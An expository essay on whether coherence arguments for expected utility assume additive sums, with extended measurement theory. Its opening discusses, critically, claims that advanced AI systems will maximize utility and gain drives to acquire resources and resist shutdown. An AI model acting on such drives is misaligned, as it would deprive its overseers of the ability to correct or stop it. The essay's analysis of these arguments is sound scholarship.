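# Additivity assumptions in coherence arguments for utility maximization

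## What do coherence theorems claim, and where can a sum enter?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Coherence arguments are arguments for this theory. Most of them claim that an agent whose choices do not fit the formula will, in some situation, end up with less of what it wants than it could have had without giving anything up. Some writers on AI safety conclude that advanced AI systems will behave as utility maximizers, with goals and with reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Expected utility is a sum over outcomes, but the arguments for it often involve other sums as well, over bets, goods or moments in time. How much the arguments support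 depends on whether they justify those sums or assume them.

Coherence theorems start from an agent's preferences. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X above Y, and it is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. Its preferences are ultimately about outcomes. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson takes an outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so if the agent cares about owning a matching set, the description must include whether the items match. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. An act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each possible state of the world. In an example from the textbook chapter *Separability*, eating a wild mushroom is an act that leaves you satisfied if the mushroom is a paddy straw and dead if it is a death cap, while leaving it alone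 is an act that leaves you hungry either way.

The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

where o₁ is the outcome of A in the first state, p₁ is the agent's probability for that state, u is its utility function, and so on through the n states. Suppose being satisfied has utility 10, being hungry 0 and being dead −1000, and the agent is 95% sure that the mushroom is safe. Eating it comes to 9.5 − 50 = −40.5. Going hungry comes to 0, so the agent goes hungry.

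### Theorems and threats

Why should anyone's preferences fit this formula? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in 1947. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit it exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other. It may be indifferent, but it never lacks a ranking.
2. Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
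3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the odds of X are good enough and loses to Y when they are bad enough.

Preferences that satisfy the first two axioms form a weak order. The whole result is a representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described numerically in a certain form. An agent that violates an axiom has no utility function of the required kind, but the theorem does not show that the agent is worse off without one.

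Exploitation arguments are meant to supply the missing penalty, and they come in two kinds. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose whatever happens. A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds a fairness condition that the agent must know the whole decision problem in advance, because losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality.

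Money-pump arguments need premises about how an agent chooses, which a representation theorem does not. Gustafsson lists ten for his money pump against incomplete preferences, including that the agent reasons backward from its later choices and that a rational agent's preferences never force it into such a loss. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. None of this makes the arguments bad, but a reader can accept the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as everyone must, without accepting any of those ten premises.

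### How the two became one claim about AI

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro was probably the first to merge the two. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement pushes AI systems toward an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work on economics, and produces drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the appendix, he tried to derive the expected utility theorem from the avoidance of "vulnerabilities", without starting from axioms.

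Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, popularized the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His first example is a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and who pays a penny to trade his way back to the slice he started with. From this and similar cases, Yudkowsky generalizes that each way of not defeating yourself corresponds to some way of being consistent. He adds that a powerful AI might go in circles too subtle for humans to notice, in which case it will look to them like an agent with consistent probabilities and utilities.

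The distinction between the theorem and the threat of exploitation soon became hard to see. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical discussion of Omohundro's later work, credits the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with showing that any agent that does not maximize expected utility can be exploited. That conclusion comes from a separate argument and is not part of the theorem.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this complaint in general form. Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the AI argument in three steps. Theorems show that any agent not representable as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. So it will be representable as an expected utility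 maximizer. He then goes through the theorems people usually cite for the first step:

- Von Neumann–Morgenstern: preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. Dominated strategies do not come into it.
- Savage: a similar result, except that the agent's probabilities come out of its preferences instead of going in as data. Again no dominated strategies.
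- Bolker–Jeffrey: one more representation theorem in the same mould.
- Dutch book arguments: a bookmaker can lock an agent into a sure loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the probability axioms, or it updates them in the wrong way. Here there is a loss, but the constraint falls on beliefs and leaves preferences alone.
- Cox: degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities. Neither losses nor preferences appear.
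- The complete class theorem: a policy for acting on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that rules no circumstance out. Here there is domination, but the theorem starts from preferences that are already complete and transitive.

The last item comes closest to what the argument needs, and Yudkowsky himself identifies it as the real argument behind his examples. It still falls short, because the theorem derives only the probabilities and takes the utilities as given. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site that hosted much of this material, lists a numerical utility function on outcomes among the theorem's assumptions.

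Thornley also finds gaps in Omohundro's derivation, which does not address completeness or continuity. Gustafsson's book is a more serious attempt, but its money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so its argument depends heavily on the money pump for completeness. Thornley thinks an agent can escape that pump by keeping track of the options it has already turned down.

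Much of the reaction to Thornley's post was about his wording. One commenter objected that the same argument would show there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since Kenneth Arrow's result also rests on assumptions that a critic may reject. Another objection was that the writers Thornley quotes never held the strict view. On this objection, a very capable AI might violate an axiom in some part of its preferences that never matters, and nobody would care. Thornley replied that he was targeting a weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility pursues a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation. None of the theorems on the list proves even this claim.

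The commenters have a case that the term is also used more loosely. Arbital defines coherence theorems as results showing that an agent must be consistent in some way or else incur a penalty, but it then adds a second class that carries no penalty, and it lists von Neumann–Morgenstern as an example. The prediction about AI, however, depends on the penalty, and Thornley seems to be right about that. Yudkowsky had conceded something close to this in a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

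Maximizing expected utility does not always protect an agent from domination either. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post reporting joint work with Jingni Yang, gives a theorem for countably infinite state spaces. On such a space, no preference relation can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and also favour one act over another whenever the first is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event that matters to the agent's preferences.

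### Five places for a sum

If the penalty has to come from arguments with premises about choice, those premises need inspection. Many of them concern addition or something close to it, and such an assumption can enter in five places.

1. Across bets or trades held together. Value additivity is the assumption that an agent values several bets together at the sum of what it would pay for each alone. In the usual Dutch book the agent names a price for a ticket and will buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. Yudkowsky grants that newcomers will find this questionable, and treats it as shorthand for a longer story.
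2. Across states of the world. The expected utility formula has one term per state, and no term depends on what happens in the others. A sure 10 and a fair coin flip between −10 and 30 both come to 10, so the formula has no room for an agent that likes the even spread for its own sake.
3. Across the parts of an outcome. *Separability* scores a flat at 1 for its size, 2 for its central location and −1 for its rent, which makes 2. This is a strong simplification. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible combinations, each of which could have its own value, whereas a sum needs at most twenty numbers. Yudkowsky's fruit trader, who counts an orange as two apples whatever else is in the basket, adds in the same way.
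4. Across time. Here the value of a life or a history is the sum of the values of its days, perhaps with later days discounted. Somebody who enjoys a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, has no such sum, because Thursday's glass is worth less after Wednesday's.
5. Between a choice point and the rest of the decision tree. Decision-tree separability is the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. No numbers need be involved. But the principle cuts a choice loose from its surroundings much as a sum cuts loose its terms, and Gustafsson relies on it through most of his book.

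An agent can satisfy all four axioms even if the values it assigns to goods do not add. Suppose it values a left shoe alone at 0, a right shoe alone at 0 and the pair at 10, and values each dollar it holds at 1. If it ranks lotteries by the expected utility of everything it would end up holding, it satisfies the axioms, even though the values of the separate shoes sum to 0, not 10.

An agent that values shoes only in pairs holds two tickets on the same fair coin, one paying a left shoe on heads and the other a right shoe on heads. Each ticket alone is worth nothing to the agent, but together they give it a half chance of a pair, and that chance is worth 5. If the second ticket pays on tails instead, the two together are worth nothing, since the agent is sure to end up with a single shoe. Summing over heads and tails gives the right value in both cases, but summing over tickets does not, because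 the values of the individual shoes don't add up to the value of a pair.

Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $10 to an agent and a single shoe is worth nothing. In the two cases below, the agent does worse if it values each shoe separately and adds the results than if it values its whole holdings. First, a seller offers the left and right shoes for $3 each. An agent that values whole holdings buys both and gains $4, while one that prices each offer alone sees two losses of $3, refuses both and misses the gain. Second, an agent that owns the pair receives an offer of $12 for it. Losing either shoe or both would reduce the value of its holdings by $10, so it gains $2 by selling. If it added the separate losses, it would value the pair at $20 and refuse the offer.

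The order of the offers can matter too. Suppose the seller offers the left shoe for $3 today and the right shoe for $9 tomorrow. Once the agent has the left shoe, it will pay $9 for the right one, because completing the pair is now worth $10 to it. It will then have spent $12 on a pair worth $10. If the agent knows both prices at the start, it will foresee this and decline the left shoe. If it doesn't, it may lose $2, but Gustafsson's fairness condition excludes losses due to ignorance.

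### Several things named "independence"

Writers use "independence" for different conditions. Coordinate independence is the condition that a component on which two options agree does not affect which of them is preferred. Applied to states of the world, it becomes the sure-thing principle, which is that states in which two acts give the same outcome do not affect the choice between them. The third axiom above is VNM independence, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. It comes in versions of different strength, and Gustafsson needs a particularly strong one. Additive separability differs from all of these conditions. It means that a sum of one function per component can represent the preference. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop "independence" without becoming exploitable, by which it means the axiom of expected utility theory, and so VNM independence.

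VNM independence is about mixing lotteries, but it is most easily misread as a rule about adding items to a basket. Suppose the shoe agent, which values a pair of shoes at 10 and a single shoe at 0, values a hat at 1 whatever shoes it owns. It prefers the hat to a left shoe. If it also gets a right shoe in either case, its preference reverses, because the hat and right shoe are worth 1 together and the two shoes are worth 10. This reversal doesn't violate VNM independence, which compares two coin flips that both give the right shoe on tails. On heads, one gives the hat and the other gives the left shoe. The flip with the hat is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 0, so the agent still prefers the one with the hat. Neither flip can give the agent both shoes, so the value of a pair doesn't affect the comparison.

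## When can an ordering be represented by a sum?

If an agent values shoes only in pairs, no sum of values for single shoes can represent its preferences. Other preferences seem to depend just as much on how components combine, but a sum can represent them once each component has the right scale. Additive conjoint measurement, a branch of measurement theory, gives conditions for telling these cases apart. It starts from a ranking of options with several components and identifies when one can score each component separately and recover the ranking from the totals. The components may be parts of an outcome, moments in time or, in expected utility theory, states of the world.

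The theory came out of a dispute about whether psychologists could measure anything. Lengths can be added physically by laying two rods end to end. In a passage that *Fundamental Measurement* quotes, the physicist Norman Campbell held in 1920 that perfect measurement depends on finding such a process of addition. Nobody can add two pleasures that way, and by the 1940s a number of physicists and philosophers had concluded that sound psychological measurement was impossible, as the psychologist Duncan Luce and his coauthor Patrick Suppes recount in *Representational Measurement Theory*. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, got round the problem by showing that comparisons between options with two or more components can be enough to put numbers on each component. In 1971 Luce, Suppes, David Krantz and Amos Tversky gave the theory its standard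 form in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*.

### Conditions that every sum satisfies

Suppose someone ranks job offers by pay, in thousands a year, and by days of holiday, and write (30, 20) for a job with a pay of 30 and 20 days off. The ranking has an additive representation if there are two functions, V₁ of pay and V₂ of holiday, such that

(x, y) is at least as good as (x′, y′) exactly when V₁(x) + V₂(y) ≥ V₁(x′) + V₂(y′).

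A ranking represented by such a sum must be a weak order, whatever the two functions are, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. It must also satisfy coordinate independence. If two jobs offer the same holiday, V₂ adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect which job ranks higher. If the better-paid job is preferred when both give 10 days, it must also be preferred when both give 40. The agent that wants shoes only in pairs violates this condition, because it wants a left shoe only if it has a right one.

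The Thomsen condition is less obvious. It concerns three levels of each component:

If (a, t) ties with (b, s), and (b, u) ties with (c, t), then (a, u) ties with (c, s).

To see why a sum requires it, write each tie as an equation and add the two:

V₁(a) + V₂(t) + V₁(b) + V₂(u) = V₁(b) + V₂(s) + V₁(c) + V₂(t)

V₁(b) and V₂(t) appear on both sides, and cancelling them shows that (a, u) and (c, s) have equal totals. Double cancellation is the Thomsen condition with "is at least as good as" in place of "ties with", and it is named for the two terms that cancel. Some writers accordingly call coordinate independence single cancellation. Double cancellation implies the Thomsen condition, because a tie is a weak preference in both directions.

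These conditions concern only comparisons, so a tester can check them on a person or an AI system without knowing V₁ or V₂. Once coordinate independence holds, three levels of each component give one real test of double cancellation, four levels give 16, and five give 100. Psychologists have run tests of this kind since 1959. Tversky and Krantz, for example, tested whether the similarity of schematic faces is a sum of contributions from their features.

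### Building the scale

Now for the opposite direction. Given only the ranking of jobs, how does one find V₁ and V₂?

We start from the job (30, 20) and set both scores to 0 there. We then choose a step in holiday, say from 20 days to 25, as a unit of measurement. The person has to care about this step, or it can't serve as a unit. This is why the theorem requires both components to be essential. A component is essential if at least one change in it makes a difference to the ranking.

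The next step is to find the pay that, with only 20 days off, exactly matches 30 with 25 days. If that pay is 32, the raise from 30 to 32 is worth one stick. The construction relies on solvability to guarantee that such a level of pay exists. Restricted solvability says that if one level of pay is too low for a tie and another is too high (or just right), then some available level gives an exact tie. Unrestricted solvability drops that condition and says that for any job and any amount of holiday, some level of pay gives an exact tie. This is a strong assumption, because it makes the scores unbounded in both directions, and it fails here if pay cannot go below zero.

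The same step can be repeated from 32. Suppose (34.5, 20) ties with (32, 25), and (37.5, 20) ties with (34.5, 25). The levels 30, 32, 34.5 and 37.5 then form a standard sequence, in which each step is worth the same to this person, even though the third raise is 3 and the first only 2. The levels get the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Luce and Suppes compare such a sequence to the centimeter marks on a ruler. The sequence keeps rising because coordinate independence implies that if 25 days beat 20 at one level of pay, they do so at every level.

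We can mark the holiday scale the same way, using the raise from 30 to 32 as the measuring stick. The first mark is 25 days, because (30, 25) already ties with (32, 20). If (30, 31) ties with (32, 25), the second mark is 31 days, so V₂ is 0 at 20 days, 1 at 25 and 2 at 31.

For the totals to represent the ranking, jobs with equal totals must tie. The three jobs with a total of 2, (30, 31), (32, 25) and (34.5, 20), tie by construction and transitivity. Among the jobs with a total of 3, (37.5, 20) and (34.5, 25) tie by construction, but our assumptions so far don't guarantee that (32, 31) ties with them. For that we need the Thomsen condition. We know that (32, 20) ties with (30, 25), and that (30, 31) ties with (34.5, 20). The pay of 30 and the 20 days each appear once on both sides of these ties, so the condition lets us cancel them and conclude that (32, 31) ties with (34.5, 25).

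Most levels of pay fall between two members of a standard sequence. To score such a level, one uses sequences with smaller and smaller steps, each time counting the steps up to that level and dividing by the number of steps from 30 to 32. As the steps shrink, this ratio converges to the score. The counts must be finite, and the Archimedean condition ensures this by ruling out any standard sequence that goes on forever between two fixed levels. Luce and Suppes describe the corresponding condition for lengths as not directly testable, since no finite set of comparisons could violate it.

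A lexicographic ordering shows why the condition is needed. Suppose a hospital ranks plans by the number of lives saved, and compares costs only when two plans save the same number. No reduction in cost, however large, makes up for saving one fewer life. If both quantities vary continuously, no real-valued function can represent this ordering, so no sum can either. The ordering also has no ties between different options, so one cannot build a standard sequence for it. Some versions of the condition therefore use sequences of preferences instead of ties.

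The theorem of Krantz and colleagues, for two components, puts these pieces together. If a ranking is a weak order and satisfies coordinate independence, the Thomsen condition, restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition, and if both components are essential, then it has an additive representation. The functions are also nearly unique. Another pair W₁ and W₂ represents the same ranking as a sum only if

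W₁ = aV₁ + b₁ and W₂ = aV₂ + b₂, with a > 0.

Each component's zero point is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The unit is arbitrary too, but both components must share it, because otherwise an increase in pay and an equally good increase in holiday would add different amounts to the sum.

Debreu had reached his version by geometry. His paper, which he reprinted as Debreu (1983), *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, uses a result about three families of curves in a plane. In the jobs example, with pay on one axis and holiday on the other, the families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines, and the indifference curves, each of which joins jobs that tie. An additive representation exists if one can stretch the two axes so that the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. Debreu's condition for this is that certain hexagons drawn along the three families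 close up, which is somewhat weaker than the Thomsen condition.

Krantz and colleagues assume solvability, whereas Debreu assumed that the components vary without gaps and that the ranking is continuous. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues for solvability because it covers more cases, including options whose components take only whole-number values or only fractions, and because he finds it closer to how people think about preferences. He also shows that when Debreu's continuity assumptions hold, the solvability approach leads to the same continuous functions.

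### An ordering that no sum fits

*Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* (Gonzales 2013) uses the function f(x, y) = x + y + min(x, y) on non-negative numbers as an example. A shoe dealer with x left shoes and y right shoes might rank his stock this way if each shoe is worth 1 to him and each complete pair is worth an extra 1. More shoes of either kind are better however many he has of the other, so his ranking satisfies coordinate independence, unlike that of the agent that cares only about pairs.

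Now compare some stocks:

| Stocks | Scores |
|---|---|
| (4, 1) and (2, 2) | 6 and 6 |
| (2, 3) and (5, 1) | 7 and 7 |
| (4, 3) and (5, 2) | 10 and 9 |

The two ties have two left shoes and one right shoe in common. Cancelling these, the Thomsen condition requires (4, 3) to tie with (5, 2), but the dealer prefers (4, 3). No choice of V₁ and V₂ can represent this ordering, because any sum that respects the two ties gives (4, 3) and (5, 2) the same value. If the dealer can own fractions of a shoe, the Thomsen condition is the only condition of the theorem that fails.

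The construction of the scale fails here because the two right shoes give conflicting measurements of left shoes. With the first right shoe as the unit, the marks for left shoes fall at 0, 1, 3 and 5, so going from 0 to 1 is worth as much as going from 1 to 3. With the second right shoe as the unit, the marks fall at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Going from 0 to 1 now takes two steps, but two steps up from 1 lead to 4, so going from 1 to 3 is worth less than going from 0 to 1. This conflict can't arise if a sum represents the ranking.

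If an agent ranks pairs of positive numbers by their product xy, a sum can represent the ranking, even though the gain in xy from one more unit of x depends on y. Since log(xy) = log x + log y and taking logarithms does not change the order, V₁ = log x and V₂ = log y represent the ranking. In Debreu's picture, logarithmic axes turn the curves of constant xy into parallel lines. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that physicists conventionally write such relations as products, although the logarithmic sum would serve equally well. The numbers have to be positive because if x can be 0, the agent is indifferent between all values of y when x is 0 but not when x is positive, which violates coordinate independence.

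A ranking can be represented by a sum even if a formula for it includes a bonus for having both components. The function x + y + xy has such a bonus, much like the dealer's, but it equals (1 + x)(1 + y) − 1, so on non-negative numbers it ranks options exactly as log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) does. Whether a formula contains an interaction is therefore a poor guide to whether the ranking is additive, and one has to test the ranking itself.

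### What a third component adds

With three or more essential components and enough solvability, coordinate independence implies the Thomsen condition, so the condition no longer has to be assumed separately. This is because a third component can be used to compare trade-offs between the other two at different levels.

Let the third component be cash, and suppose that (a, t) ties with (b, s) and that (b, u) ties with (c, t). By coordinate independence, both ties hold at any common level of cash. Pick an amount m, and find the amount m′ that makes (b, t, m′) tie with (a, t, m), so that the change in cash makes up for having b instead of a. Then:

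1. (a, u, m) ties with (b, u, m′), because t was common to both sides of the tie just found, and coordinate independence allows u in its place.
2. (b, u, m′) ties with (c, t, m′), by the second of the original ties.
3. (c, t, m′) ties with (c, s, m). This holds because (b, t, m′) ties with (a, t, m), which ties with (b, s, m) by the first of the original ties. The b is common to the two ends of that chain, and c can take its place.

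So (a, u, m) ties with (c, s, m), as the Thomsen condition requires. We only need to solve for the amount m′, which always exists under unrestricted solvability. Krantz and colleagues get the same result from restricted solvability, with more work.

Suppose the shoe dealer values cash at face value and ranks holdings of x left shoes, y right shoes and m in cash by x + y + min(x, y) + m. He can have either two left shoes or 3 in cash. If he has no right shoes, he takes the cash, since 3 beats 2. If he has two right shoes, he takes the left ones, since 6 beats 5. The right shoes are common to both options and still affect the choice, so coordinate independence fails. With shoes alone, only the Thomsen condition could show that his ranking fits no sum, but once cash is a component, testing coordinate independence is enough.

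In practice some components are solvable and others are not. Gonzales has in mind medical decisions, where money and length of life vary smoothly but states of health do not. For options with at least three components, Gonzales proves that a ranking can be represented by a sum if two components satisfy unrestricted solvability and the ranking satisfies the weak order, coordinate independence and Archimedean conditions, as well as the Thomsen condition on the two solvable components. If three components are solvable, the Thomsen condition need not be assumed.

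When two components are solvable, the proof first builds their scales in the classical way. It then scores each level of every other component by the change in a solvable component that offsets it. For example, if money and length of life are solvable, a state of health gets its score from the amount of money that makes up for it. Coordinate independence ensures that this amount does not depend on length of life, and that the change in length of life that would make up for the same state of health does not depend on money.

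Gonzales also shows that the third component has to be rich enough to supply the m′ in the argument above. He constructs a ranking with two solvable components and a third that takes only two values. The ranking satisfies coordinate independence throughout but violates the Thomsen condition. Near the origin, its indifference curves are those of x + y + min(x, y).

### When there are too few options

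Solvability fails badly when every component has only a few levels, and here the list of conditions grows. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, gives a small example. Each component has four levels, and the entries are scores that rank the sixteen options:

| Second component | First = 0 | First = 1 | First = 2 | First = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
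| 1 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 33 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so coordinate independence holds. Double cancellation also holds, and the Thomsen condition holds trivially because no two ties in the table overlap in the way it describes. But there are three ties: (0, 3) with (1, 1) at 9, (1, 0) with (0, 2) at 6, and (2, 2) with (3, 0) at 24. If a sum represented the ordering, each tie would give an equation, and adding the three equations and cancelling common terms would imply that (2, 3) ties with (3, 1). Their scores are 27 and 30, so no sum can represent the ordering.

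Detecting this takes four comparisons. In general, a cancellation condition of order m involves m + 1 pairs of options. On each component, the levels on the left sides of the pairs are a rearrangement of those on the right sides, so the two sides have equal totals under any sum. If the left option is at least as good in each of the first m pairs, it therefore cannot be strictly better in the last one. Coordinate independence is the case of order one, double cancellation is a case of order two, and the table violates a condition of order three.

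Finding scores for a finite set of options means solving a list of linear inequalities and equations, one for each comparison. Such a list has no solution exactly when some selection from it, perhaps with repeats, adds up to a contradiction. Larger sets allow contradictions that only a longer selection reveals, so there is no end to the conditions. Dana Scott and Amos Tversky independently worked out the full set of conditions for finite structures in 1964. Wakker notes that these conditions form an infinite sequence of axioms, with no straightforward way to test them all. For one particular finite table, however, a computer can try to solve the inequalities directly.

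A rich set of options shortens the sequence of cancellation conditions, because it supplies intermediate ties that break a long contradiction into short ones. One solvable component is generally not enough. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* has an example in which the first component, x, can be any number and the second, y, is 0, 2, 4 or 6. An option scores x + y at the first three levels of y. At level 6 it scores x + 6 plus a wave that stays between 0 and 0.5 and repeats every two units of x. The Thomsen condition holds because the wave's period matches the spacing of the levels. But (0, 6) ties with (2, 4), (2, 0) with (0, 2), and (0.5, 2) with (2.5, 0), and in an additive representation these ties would require (0.5, 6) to tie with (2.5, 4). Those two options score 6.625 and 6.5, so the ordering has no additive representation. *Two Factor Conjoint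 Measurement With One Solvable Component* generalizes this with a family of counterexamples and concludes that cancellation conditions of any order may be necessary.

Two solvable components can also be too few if their range is short. Let the first two components run from 1 to 2, and let the third be 1 or 2. At level 1 of the third component the score is x + y, and at level 2 it is exp(x + y) − 4. Within each level the first two components trade off one for one, and Gonzales shows that coordinate independence and the Thomsen condition both hold. But comparisons between the levels make a rise of about 0.08 in the first component worth as much as a rise of about 0.61 in the second, and no sum allows both rates of exchange. To exclude such cases with three components, Gonzales adds a further cancellation condition, which he calls the scaling axiom. With four or more, he also needs the levels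 of the discrete components to be linked by trade-offs in the other components. Otherwise the discrete components could reproduce the four-by-four table, with gaps of at least 3 between its distinct scores, while the solvable components contribute at most 2.

Uniqueness can fail too. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* gives an example with two components that run from 0 to 1 and a third that adds 0, 4 or 9 points. The first two together can never make up for a change in the third, so replacing 0, 4 and 9 with 0, 40 and 1,000 would leave the ranking unchanged. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine how much more the top level is worth than the middle one.

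The conditions are simpler in one kind of discrete case, where restricted solvability holds and some component has two levels with nothing in between. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, proves that the scores can then be whole numbers with no gaps. The Thomsen condition doesn't have to be assumed separately. With two components, a weak order with the Archimedean property needs only coordinate independence to have an additive representation, and with more components a weaker condition is enough. The result doesn't apply to the shoe dealer if he deals in whole shoes, because restricted solvability then fails. With one right shoe in stock, his score is 1 if he has no left shoe and 3 if he has one, so no number of left shoes gives him the 2 he would get from two right shoes alone.

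### Which conditions could an exploitation argument support?

Weak order, coordinate independence, the Thomsen condition, all the other cancellation conditions and the Archimedean condition are necessary, because any ranking that fits a sum satisfies them. Solvability and essentialness are structural conditions. The proof uses them, but a ranking can fit a sum without satisfying them. For example, if employers offer only three levels of pay, solvability may fail, but the person can still rank jobs by V₁ + V₂.

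This limits what Dutch books and money pumps could establish. Suppose someone argued that any agent whose preferences violate solvability is open to a sure loss. The argument would apply to the person with three levels of pay. But he ranks every job by a single number and never pays to end up with a job he likes less than one he could have kept, so he maximizes in exactly the way that coherence arguments are meant to justify. No sound exploitation argument can therefore show that preferences must satisfy a structural condition, and anyone who uses the theorem to get from "this agent cannot be exploited" to "this agent maximizes a sum" has to assume separately that the options are rich enough.

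Structural conditions can depend on preferences as well as on which options exist, as an example from Wakker shows. Imagine a person who ranks triples of numbers and cares only whether each number is positive, zero or negative. The first two numbers each add 1, 0 or −1 to a triple's score, the third adds 5, 0 or −5, and the person ranks triples by score. Every possible triple is available, but solvability still fails, because changing the third number can only shift the score in steps of 5, which cannot offset a difference of 1 in the first. The failure comes from the preferences, but it is not a defect in them, since a sum represents the ranking.

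Wakker then changes the example so that, when the third numbers count equally, the person prefers a positive first number and a zero second number to the reverse, although the scores are equal. The preferences still satisfy coordinate independence, but no sum represents them. A scientist who sampled this person's choices would find no violation of weak order or coordinate independence. If he took solvability for a harmless technicality, he would wrongly conclude from the three-component theorem that a sum exists. His own data contain two ties that by the Thomsen condition imply a third, but the person has a strict preference there instead, which rules out a sum.

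The conditions necessary for a sum are a more natural target for an exploitation argument, but someone can violate them and still avoid losses. The shoe dealer breaks the Thomsen condition, and once cash is among his holdings he breaks coordinate independence as well. He still ranks everything he might own by one number. As long as he compares whole stocks and looks ahead to what he will end up with, no series of trades can leave him with a stock he likes less than one he could have kept for free. Any argument that he is incoherent therefore needs a premise about adding up the values of separate shoes, or another premise with the same effect.

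## Which additivity does expected utility contain?

An act gives one outcome in each state of the world, so an agent that ranks acts is ranking options with several components, like a person ranking jobs by pay and holiday. The expected utility formula p₁·u(o₁) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ) is an additive representation of such a ranking, with one term per state. The same function u appears in every term, though additive representations in general need not use the same function for each component. The sum and the common function come from different axioms, and neither implies that the agent adds up the values of the parts of an outcome.

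### One function for each state

*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) illustrates the sure-thing principle with a race between three horses. One bet pays $3 if the first horse wins, nothing if the second wins and $7 if the third wins. Another pays $3, $1 and $5. An agent that prefers the first bet must still prefer it when both bets pay $4 instead of $3 on the first horse.

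This is coordinate independence with states as the components, so the theorems on additive representations carry over. Suppose that outcomes are amounts of money in some interval, that at least three states matter to the agent, and that its preferences are a continuous weak order. Then the sure-thing principle holds exactly when a sum

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

represents the preferences, where xⱼ is the amount the act pays in state j. The Thomsen condition does not have to be assumed, because there is a third component.

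The functions in this sum can have different shapes. Take a man who doesn't know whether he will be healthy, mildly ill or seriously ill next year. If he is seriously ill, $10,000 will pay for an operation, and further money will be of little use to him. Two of his functions might run as follows, with amounts in between getting scores in between:

| Money | Score if healthy | Score if seriously ill |
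|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| $20,000 | 4 | 7 |

His preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, since a sum represents them. But they don't fit the expected utility formula with a single utility function for money. The second $10,000 is worth as much as the first in the healthy state, but only a sixth as much in the ill state. Multiplying a common u by different probabilities cannot produce both ratios. Choosing other functions doesn't help, because an additive representation is unique apart from its zero points and its common unit.

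We can still write each function as a probability times a utility, Vⱼ = pⱼ·uⱼ, if each state has its own utility function. Economists call this state-dependent expected utility. But any positive probabilities fit the man's choices equally well. The 6 in the table could be a probability of 0.1 times a utility of 60, or 0.5 times 12. So an exploitation argument that established the sure-thing principle, together with the other conditions of the theorem, would give us a sum over states, but it wouldn't establish how likely the agent thinks each state is, or that the agent wants the same things in all of them.

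### A common utility function

The statistician Leonard Savage developed the sure-thing principle between 1950 and 1952. In his 1954 book, he illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republican would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) points out that Savage left this principle informal and used it to motivate two separate axioms, P2 and P3. P2 is the sure-thing principle in the sense used here. P3 concerns state-independence and requires that if an agent prefers one outcome to another for certain, it also prefers getting the first outcome to getting the second in any event that matters, whatever it gets if that event doesn't occur. Neither axiom implies the other.

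The man who may fall ill satisfies P3 too, because he prefers more money to less in every state. He violates Savage's P4, which requires that which event an agent bets on not depend on the stakes. Suppose he can bet on either health or serious illness, and receives $10,000 if he is right and nothing otherwise. He bets on illness, which scores 6 against 2 for health. Now suppose he receives $20,000 if he is right and $10,000 otherwise. Health scores 4 + 6 = 10 and illness scores 2 + 7 = 9, and the third state adds the same amount to both, so he bets on health. If his bets showed what he believes, he would think illness more likely than health at the first stakes and less likely at the second.

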